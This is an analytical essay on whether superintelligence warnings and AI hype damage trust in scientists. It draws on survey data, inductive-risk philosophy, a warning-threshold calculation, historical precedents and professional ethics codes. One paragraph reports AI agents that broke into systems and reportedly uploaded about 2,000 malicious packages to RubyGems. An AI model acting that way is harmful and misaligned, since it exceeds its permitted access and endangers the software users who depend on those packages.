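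Zhang's result shows that distrust can spread from one institution to scientists who had no part in what it did, since Trump supporters declined articles by vaccine researchers who had not endorsed anybody. But the cause was a party endorsement in an election, by a journal that many people regard as the voice of science. Hinton speaks for himself, and in 2025 AI was a much less partisan issue than science in general or the climate. The danger will grow if voters come to see fear of superintelligence as a liberal opinion, or if scientific societies start officially endorsing one side of the dispute. Even then, people would be punishing scientists for taking the wrong side, not for exaggerating.

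### Has trust in science fallen?

If hype about AI were damaging science as a whole, one might expect general trust in scientists to fall when the hype was loudest, and at first sight it did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who considered scientists trustworthy fell from 67% in February 2023 to 59% in combined surveys from November 2023 and February 2024. The share who considered them competent fell from 77% to 70%. The open letter on pausing AI and the statement on extinction both appeared in that period.

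The dates are the only link, however. The center pointed to sustained attacks on climate and Covid-19 science as well as to concern about AI. The following year also had plenty of AI hype, but the scores for scientists in general didn't change significantly.

More recent surveys don't fit the argument any better. *Americans' confidence in scientists*, a Pew Research Center report by Kikuchi (2026), finds that most Americans still trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer than before the pandemic. That decline began with Covid-19, before ChatGPT was released. The largest survey is the Global Monitor, published in October by Wellcome (2026), a British health research foundation. It had more than 140,000 respondents in 140 countries. Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) reports that trust has fallen back to its pre-pandemic level,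 and has fallen most among people whose finances are insecure. AI hype seems an unlikely explanation for that pattern.

*Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the United States is an exception to the decline. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and so is much of the argument about extinction. If hype were a major cause of falling trust, trust should also have fallen in the country with the most hype. *Ranked* (Voronoi, 2026), which charts Wellcome's figures, puts the United States thirteenth in the world, with 52.5% of people trusting science "a lot". Spain comes first with 67.9%.

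These comparisons could rule out a large effect but not a small one, because trust in science depends on so much else. They also came too early to show how the warnings of autumn 2026 affected trust. Wellcome conducted its interviews in 2025, Pew's report came out in January, and King's College London published its results before most people in Britain had heard of Jacob Coxon.

Even if trust falls in 2027, hype will be only one possible cause. *Below the Surface* suggests that AI could also hurt scientists by giving people answers so convenient and well fitted to their preferences that researchers seem obsolete. A survey that recorded only falling trust would not show whether people had been put off by exaggeration or had stopped listening to scientists because a chatbot is easier to ask.

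### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether hype about superintelligence lowers trust in scientists generally. Existing methods would be enough to do it.

Researchers could give Kotcher's fictional scientist a forecast about AI. In half the versions he would say that something will happen by a certain date, and in the other half that it has a one in ten chance of happening by then. Some participants would then learn that it had happened, some that it had not, and some would not be told the outcome. That makes six groups, and a seventh would read an ordinary news story about AI with no forecast in it. Everyone would then rate the scientist, AI scientists, medical scientists and scientists in general. As in Zhang's experiment, the researchers would also offer articles about vaccines, since what people choose to read is better evidence than what they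 say about trust. They would explain the fiction at the end and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

The experiment would need many participants because effects on trust in all scientists are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. For a tenth of a standard deviation, that is 1,600 people per group, or 11,200 across seven groups. A difference of that size would be about a tenth of a point on Walter and colleagues' scale, a sixth of the gap in trustworthiness between AI scientists and scientists in general.

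If the failed forecast lowered only the ratings of the man who made it, the public would be judging sensibly and the museum's fear would be misplaced. If ratings of medical scientists also fell, and participants passed over the vaccine articles, the argument would have its first direct support. The versions with a probability would show whether giving honest odds protects a scientist whose forecast doesn't come true. If participants punished "one in ten" as severely as "will", that would be bad for everyone who gives careful warnings.

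One story in an online survey can't reproduce the effect of years of headlines, so finding no effect would not rule out a gradual loss of credibility. Panels that question the same people repeatedly are better suited to detecting one. Annenberg's panel already has a record of opinions from before September 2026, and another wave asking whether AI scientists exaggerate would help a good deal.

### Other ways to lose trust

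Scientists could also lose public trust by saying too little about superintelligence. People who want them to say less usually overlook this, comparing the harm of a false alarm only with that of nothing happening. If scientists privately feared a disaster, kept quiet to protect their reputation, and the disaster came, the public would have far better reason to distrust them than after a failed forecast. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lower trust in the American weather service.

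*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives starker examples from volcanoes. In 1976, people were evacuated from around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, and no major eruption followed. (The paper mistakenly places the evacuation on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name.) The paper reports that people who later assessed the evacuation considered it justified, while failures to warn brought lasting criticism at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. These four cases are a small sample, chosen to illustrate a point. They also concern a danger that everybody agrees is real, and people who live beside a volcano know that it may still erupt even if it stays quiet this year.

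Confident reassurance can also damage trust in science. In 1989 a committee of scientists advising the British government judged that BSE, or mad cow disease, was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years without that warning, and in 1990 one of them offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. When the government announced in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, public trust in official scientific advice fell sharply, including trust in scientists who had been careful.

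Sceptics about superintelligence run the same risk. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, says of people who warn of extinction that the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not". The article lists predicted catastrophes that never came, from the population bomb to peak oil. Rode and Fischbeck's work shows that such a list would look the same whether the next warning was true or false. If AI caused a disaster well short of extinction, people would remember flat dismissals like the one quoted. A sceptic who calls the danger improbable and gives reasons takes a much smaller risk.

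Public disputes between scientists may damage the credibility of science, whoever turns out to be right. The French remember the evacuation of Guadeloupe partly for a bitter public dispute between two prominent scientists, Claude Allègre, who thought the danger serious, and Haroun Tazieff, who thought the evacuation needless. Hinton and LeCun shared a prize for the same body of work but flatly contradict each other about the risk of extinction, and the public could naturally conclude that neither knows anything.

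If disagreement is the problem, more careful wording by individual scientists will not solve it. They could only hide it by pretending to agree, which might well backfire. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that climate scientists who try to present a united front make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. In the King's College London survey, Britons' trust depended less on scientists' expertise than on whether people felt that scientists were "on the side of people like them". People who judge scientists this way may accept that Hinton and LeCun contradict each other, but lose trust if they suspect that both are speaking for an industry.

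## The case for warning the public, and the cost of false alarms

A scientist who suspects a danger can make the mistake of raising a false alarm or of keeping quiet about a real threat. Waiting for better evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but the danger may arrive while she waits. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that the amount of evidence she needs depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

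### Inductive risk

The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. Inspectors who check a drug for a lethal dose of poison need to be surer than inspectors who check a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

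Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, applies this reasoning to science that governments use. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Scientists also have to choose which error to risk, even when they record data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then checked slides of their livers for tumours. Three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classing a doubtful slide as healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while classing it as cancerous risks needless regulation.

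An obvious reply is that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and she could be wrong about that too. Douglas adds that scientists often can't estimate their own error rates. Studies of rare cancers, for example, rely on death certificates, and nobody knows exactly how often these are wrong. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Reporting a probability still involves the scientist's judgement, but it hides much less of it than simply saying "safe" or "dangerous" would.

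Douglas also insists that values and evidence are different things, so the horror of extinction is no reason to think it likely.

### When to warn

To put the argument into numbers, let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the harm a false alarm would do, and *M* the harm a missed warning would have prevented. For simplicity, suppose that a correct warning and a correct silence do no harm.

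- If the scientist warns, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
- If she keeps quiet, she is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pM*.

Warning is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed warning are equally bad, the threshold for warning the public is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure. For a catastrophe, failing to warn is the worse mistake. If it is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. A scientist could then be 99.8% sure that nothing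 will happen and still have good reason to warn the public. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for human extinction by AI this century would be well above the threshold.

However, *M* is easy to exaggerate. Suppose that extinction is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, but one more warning has only a 1% chance of preventing it. *M* is then ten times *F*, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The first eminent scientist to warn of a danger probably does more to prevent it than the hundredth, who therefore needs a higher probability to justify joining in. *M* also depends on what the warning says. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as losing their jobs. If so, scientists who talk only about extinction prevent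 less harm than they hope.

The threshold also rises if a false alarm makes people ignore later warnings. Let *q* be the chance that an equally bad danger turns out to be real later on, and *w* the share of a later warning's benefit that is lost because people remember the false alarm. Each false alarm then costs *F* + *qwM*. With *M* still a thousand times *F*, the threshold changes like this:

| Chance of a real danger later (*q*) | Benefit lost after a false alarm (*w*) | Threshold for warning now |
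|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 9.2% |

In the last row, the threshold would stay above 9% however large *M* became, because the worse a catastrophe would be, the more it matters that people still listen to the next warning about it. Nobody knows the value of *w* for superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether it is above zero even for tornadoes. But *q* could be high, because the later danger may be the same one arriving late. If a scientist announces that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, a more capable system may still threaten people in 2040, when fewer of them will be listening. This is a strong reason not to give a confident date in a warning.

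### Price's low bar

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns this reasoning against people who dismiss the risk from AI. The more disastrous a failure would be, he argues, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for risk, equivalent to the one scientists all know, "correlation is not causation". Price is not a neutral observer, since he is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

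Price's main target is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. He objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out doomsday with the certainty such a large risk requires, when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell took it seriously. He does not claim that doomsday is likely. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof because a wrongful conviction is so bad. In a dispute about catastrophe, Price argues, the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss the risk, even if they are experts.

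Price compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers who worked on its booster rockets argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers' own managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a risk limit taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every ten million flights.

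The comparison is useful but too favorable to the people who warn about AI. The *Challenger* engineers knew the seals very well and asked only to delay the launch until warmer weather, so a false alarm would have done little harm. Price concedes that their expertise was much clearer than anyone's is on AI. A long halt to AI development would be a much greater loss than a postponed launch.

#### Would it justify any catastrophe story?

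If a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe is enough to deserve attention, almost any story about the end of the world seems to qualify. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

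Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". As evidence he cites a 2021 survey of people who work on the long-term risks of AI, most of whom presumably chose that work because they were worried. The survey by Grace and colleagues is better evidence for his claim, since more than half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 5% or more.

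A more general reply is that anyone can invent a story in which stopping AI kills everyone, perhaps because only AI could have cured the next plague. If neither story has evidence, *F* is as large as *M* and the threshold rises back to 50%. High stakes alone can't show which story to act on, so people who want to be taken seriously still have to give reasons.

#### Are the probabilities invented?

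A second objection is that nobody has data from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Price answers that the shuttle case differs only in degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials either. He argues that decision-makers have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The shuttle's record supports him. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, about 1 in 68, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate than their managers' reassuring one.

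But the estimates are too rough for the formula to settle whether a particular scientist should warn. Informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to above 10%, and reasonable assumptions put the threshold anywhere from 0.1% to 9%. The formula is better for finding out what two people disagree about. LeCun, for instance, could reject the case for warning because he thinks the probability is below 0.1%, or because he thinks false alarms do a lot of harm, and these claims need different evidence.

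#### Investigating and asserting

The most serious objection is that a probability high enough to justify investigating a danger may be too low to justify asserting it. Each response has its own downside if the danger is unreal. A study costs little, but telling the public about a one in twenty chance of catastrophe is likely to frighten some people, and a worldwide ban on a technology could deprive people of its benefits. A scientist can use the threshold to decide when one of these responses is worth making, but a 5% chance is never grounds for saying "this will happen".

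The Manhattan Project is a good example, and gives a partial answer to Rudner's question. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues did not need strong evidence to take this seriously, though Teller would have needed far more to announce that it would happen. They did the calculations, found that the heat would escape too fast for the reaction to sustain itself, and wrote up a fuller analysis in 1946.

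Price can accept all this, because his principle is about taking risks seriously. It also applies to denials such as LeCun's, because a mistaken reassurance could do great harm. But Price's talk of burdens should not discourage sceptics from making their case. Teller's colleagues worked through the physics and showed that his fear was groundless. A sceptic who gives a low probability and explains why is doing the same kind of work.

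### Scientists who say too little

Scientists also consider how a mistake would harm them, and climate science offers some evidence that this makes them too quiet. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2007) describes being questioned by a lawyer for car manufacturers after saying that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails.

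Hansen blamed "scientific reticence". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative. When Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research. He suggested that scientists fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns" because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

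Hansen admitted that he could not prove any of this, and BioEd Online reported that other scientists were uncomfortable with his impatience. His colleagues may have been too quiet, but that doesn't mean he was right. As an illustration, he supposed that melting ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double each decade, for a total of about five metres this century. Satellite records so far show no such doubling.

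*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) provides more systematic evidence by reviewing comparisons of climate projections with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. It rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted, while temperatures rose about as much as expected. Overestimates were less common, though the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming. Brysse and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because their profession values restraint and because critics attack them for exaggerating.

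They also describe a false alarm from February 1992, when NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that a major ozone hole might open that spring. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011. The false alarm made the scientists themselves less willing to give the next warning, an effect the threshold calculation leaves out.

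Later evidence on sea level is more mixed. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the sea rose by 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly made up for it. The 1996 projection equals about 2.7 millimetres a year, which is closer to the truth than the 2001 projection. Whether scientists appear to understate the rise therefore depends on which report is chosen.

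AI researchers have underestimated progress too, but mostly in surveys, where they had little reason to fear embarrassment. Hansen's glaciologists are more like the executives who, according to Coxon, sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His colleagues confirmed that many people at Anthropic were afraid. But Hansen lost funding after raising an alarm, whereas an AI researcher who raises one today may gain an enormous audience. *Sensational Science*, a philosophical paper about research on extinct human relatives, argues that scientists' awareness of the publicity and career advantages of a sensational topic can influence their decisions, and that this combines badly with inductive risk. Both pressures can operate in the same field, leading cautious specialists to say less than they believe and people who enjoy attention to say more.

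### Two precedents

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a warning about nuclear war to reporters in London. Albert Einstein, one of its eleven signatories, had signed it shortly before his death. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and noted that the experts described the worst results as possible but not certain. A conference followed in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and gave rise to a lasting international organisation (Pugwash, *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, 1955).

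People who warn about superintelligence often invoke scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons, but those weapons already existed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* notes that both the United States and the Soviet Union had demonstrated hydrogen bombs by 1955. Scientists could measure the blast and the fallout, and the main uncertainty was whether governments would use the bombs. Scientists still disagree about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would do.

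The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 are a better precedent for acting before anyone knows whether a danger is real. Researchers had just learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

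Asilomar suggests that scientists can raise a largely false alarm with modest losses and no lasting disgrace. But the biologists were asking for a short pause in their own work. Few companies were involved, and researchers could test the danger by checking in the laboratory whether their altered bacteria could survive outside it. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and no experiment can show in advance how a superintelligence would behave.

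### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, now one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, once sharply criticized superintelligence hype. In January 2022 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* published an article about predictions by Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, including one that AI would be a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. Bengio responded with *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, which the blog jovmean dates to 24 January 2022. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI, that the best researchers could make such predictions only as part of a science fiction film, and that people should be more wary of a prediction the more precise it seemed.

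In the same essay, though, Bengio was confident that people would be able to build AI smarter than themselves. He reasoned that human brains are complex machines, so at least that level of intelligence is possible, and that AI could have more memory and fewer biases. He doubted only that it would be *wildly* more intelligent, since some computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He also wanted governments to start regulating at once because nobody knew how fast the technology would advance. A week later CTV News ran the essay as *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain* (2022), under a headline that said not to rule it out, which made Bengio look like a believer when his own title had made him look like a sceptic.

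Bengio's later change of mind was therefore mainly about timing and danger. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, it began around January 2023, when he was testing ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses and realised that it was mastering language. Alan Turing had seen language as a test of whether machines could think. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and that what he was playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years before.

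By October 2025 Bengio was saying that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years, the sort of forecast he had criticised in 2022. He had better evidence by 2025, and "could" and "a few years" are much less precise than Gawdat's dates. Still, his earlier advice to distrust precise forecasts applies to warnings as well as promises. In May 2026 he said that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable (80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 2026). The 1% is a threshold, though listeners could easily mistake it for an estimate of the risk. Someone who would warn the public at a 1% risk must think a missed warning is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

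To Bengio's credit, he publicly gave up a more comfortable view of a field he had helped to create. But he did so because of a chatbot that everyone could use, and LeCun saw the same progress without becoming alarmed. Bengio's change of mind therefore shows only that the evidence can persuade a well-informed critic of hype. He also now promotes his own remedy, "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals, so he has a professional interest in people accepting his account of the problem.

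### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

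One group of participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about its immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

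The headlines about extinction worked as expected. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
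|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The only clearly significant change after this correction was the increase of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would cause. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's fair summary that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

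The experiments are limited because participants read a few headlines once, while the public has heard about extinction for years. More importantly, people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence cannot spend the same hours on discrimination by hiring software, and a foundation cannot give the same money to both causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the findings are evidence against individuals being distracted, but says that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

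Researchers could test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms by counting hearings, bills and grants on those harms before and after a surge of warnings, such as that of September 2026. Until someone does, the best evidence is indirect. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He thought the claim had failed for both public policy and individual opinion, since people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts without wanting to work together.

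### Do they misdirect policy?

O'Shaughnessy (2023) makes a more detailed case about governments in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. He raises concerns that fear of superintelligence would divert resources, justify costly policies and exclude important voices.

On resources, he pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which he said applied only to future models more powerful than any then in existence and so did little about products already on sale. He also wrote that Altman, in testimony to Congress, had talked about hypothetical systems and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. Both examples show how a company can use a distant danger to avoid questions about the present. But six weeks later President Biden signed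 an executive order that addressed both future and present risks, with safety reporting for the most powerful models and instructions to government agencies on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both sets of measures.

The events of 2026 make it harder to treat present and feared harms as rivals. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, discusses Coxon's warning alongside a series of real break-ins by AI agents. For example, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a library of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called their actions benign. A law requiring companies to contain and monitor their agents would address both kinds of harm. Futrelle reports that Coxon's posts set off new demands for regulation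 in Washington, so his warning may have drawn attention to these incidents. Such a warning would do much less to help someone who was refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

O'Shaughnessy's second concern, about harmful policies, is the stronger one. If governments required a licence to train advanced AI, large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones or open-source projects. A belief that superintelligence is imminent could also push the United States to tighten its restrictions on China's access to computer chips, which might make conflict more likely. Each policy has its own *F* in the threshold, so a warning that justifies safety tests may not justify licensing or tighter chip restrictions.

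But the harm a policy does depends partly on what it forbids. If sceptics are right that nobody can build superintelligence, a narrow ban on building it would do very little harm, apart from the expense of enforcement and any ordinary AI research it blocked by mistake. It would do the most harm if boosters are right that superintelligence is near and would be safe. A sceptic can still object that officials would draw the line badly, but has less reason than a booster to complain about lost benefits.

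O'Shaughnessy also relied on technical doubts that have aged badly. He suggested that supposed discoveries by AI belonged to scientists who had recast old problems in a form that machines could handle. That view was reasonable in 2023, but by 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems. He acknowledged that evidence might emerge that superintelligence was more than science fiction. The mathematical results are evidence that AI can go much further than he expected, though they don't show that superintelligence is imminent.

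His concern about excluded voices doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. When governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they discuss it in forums such as the National Security Council and the G7, which focus on competition between great powers and the interests of rich countries. Civil rights groups know most about how automated decisions affect the people subject to them, and poorer countries will have to live with what the rich ones decide. Neither is likely to be invited to these discussions, even if the fear that put AI on the agenda is justified.

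## What scientists owe the public when they speak

A scientist who is right to warn or reassure the public can still do it badly. Professional societies have long had rules about how their members should speak. They wrote these rules with software, bridges and laboratory results in mind, but many also apply to claims about superintelligence.

### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, has the most detailed code. Under ACM (2018), computing professionals must not make "deliberately false or misleading claims" and should be honest about the limits of their competence and forthright about conflicts of interest. They also have "an additional obligation to report any signs of system risks" that might cause harm. But they should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks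 can itself be harmful". The code covers students and "influencers" as well as engineers, so it applies to the head of an AI company even if he isn't a scientist.

Engineers have a similar code. The *Code of Ethics* of IEEE, the main international engineering society, commits members to being "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data". They must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and must acknowledge and correct their errors. Under the current version, they should also help society understand what new technologies can do, explicitly including intelligent systems.

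The *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* asks researchers who speak to the public to be open about how solid the evidence is, what remains unknown and which values have influenced their work. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, last revised the code in 2023.

None of the three codes specifies how much evidence a speculative claim needs. ACM's ban on deliberately misleading people doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, Soares or LeCun, who all seem to believe what they say. IEEE's rule about basing estimates on "available data" works for an engineer estimating the load on a bridge. But there is plenty of data on what AI can do and none on superintelligence, so one member could read the rule as forbidding any estimate and another as allowing every estimate. ACM recognises inductive risk when it warns about misguided reports, but it leaves members to decide which mistake is worse.

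Enforcement is weak. ACM and IEEE can expel members who break the rules, but nobody needs to belong to either society to work in AI, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising. Universities and research funders apply the European code mostly to faked data and plagiarism rather than to reckless forecasts on podcasts. Scientists who hype superintelligence therefore risk little more than their reputations, and only if somebody checks their claims.

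### The duties that come with the job

Nobody should lie or frighten strangers without good reason, and that applies to a plumber who posts that AI will kill everyone by 2030 as much as to Hinton. But readers can treat the plumber's post like any neighbour's opinion, while most people who hear Hinton can't check his reasoning and believe him because of who he is. A scientist who accepts this trust should do the checking her listeners can't. She should know the evidence before she speaks, say how strong it is and mention the best argument against her view.

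A scientist may also have to speak up when other people don't. Anyone who sees a danger should warn others, but some dangers are visible only to specialists. Hubinger and Marks, for instance, could confirm what people inside Anthropic believed, which hardly anyone outside the company could do.

Scientists have a duty not to hype their work because hype first harms the people who act on it. A medical student who gave up radiology on Hinton's advice would have lost a good career whatever happened to the reputation of science. Scientists often give another reason, that hype erodes the public's trust in science. *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (Master and Resnik, 2013) observed that many scholars made this claim about biotechnology although researchers knew little about whether it was true, and called for empirical studies. The evidence on AI is still thin, but the duty doesn't depend on it.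 If reputation were the only reason to avoid hype, a scientist could exaggerate freely whenever she was sure that nobody would find out.

Scientists are also entitled to speak as citizens. When Bengio says he can't bear to leave his grandchildren's future to chance, he is speaking as a grandfather, and his knowledge of neural networks gives him no special authority. Journalists will introduce him as a Turing Award winner anyway, so he has to make clear which role he is speaking in. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer advised scientists to separate what they say as scientists from what they say about their values "as a member of the human race" (*Michael Oppenheimer delivers American Geophysical Union’s first Stephen Schneider Lecture*, 2010).

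Employees also have to distinguish their own views from their employer's, because the ACM tells them not to speak for an organisation without its permission. Hubinger's statement that "we" believe AI could kill everyone is a borderline case. He was speaking for himself about his colleagues' opinions, but some readers will have taken "we" to mean the company.

### The double ethical bind

During the hot, dry American summer of 1988, newspapers and television suddenly linked the weather to the greenhouse effect. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had argued for years that the greenhouse effect was dangerous, so he was partly pleased by the attention. But in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) also feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, the public would lose interest and his field would lose some of its credibility, even though no single summer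 could prove or disprove a trend.

Schneider said scientists are in a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method obliges them to mention every caveat. But they also want to make the world better, which means getting people's attention, and a twenty-second television spot that reaches 50 million people has no room for caveats. He had no formula for resolving this, but he thought scientists should still speak, because those who refuse leave the job to others who may do it worse.

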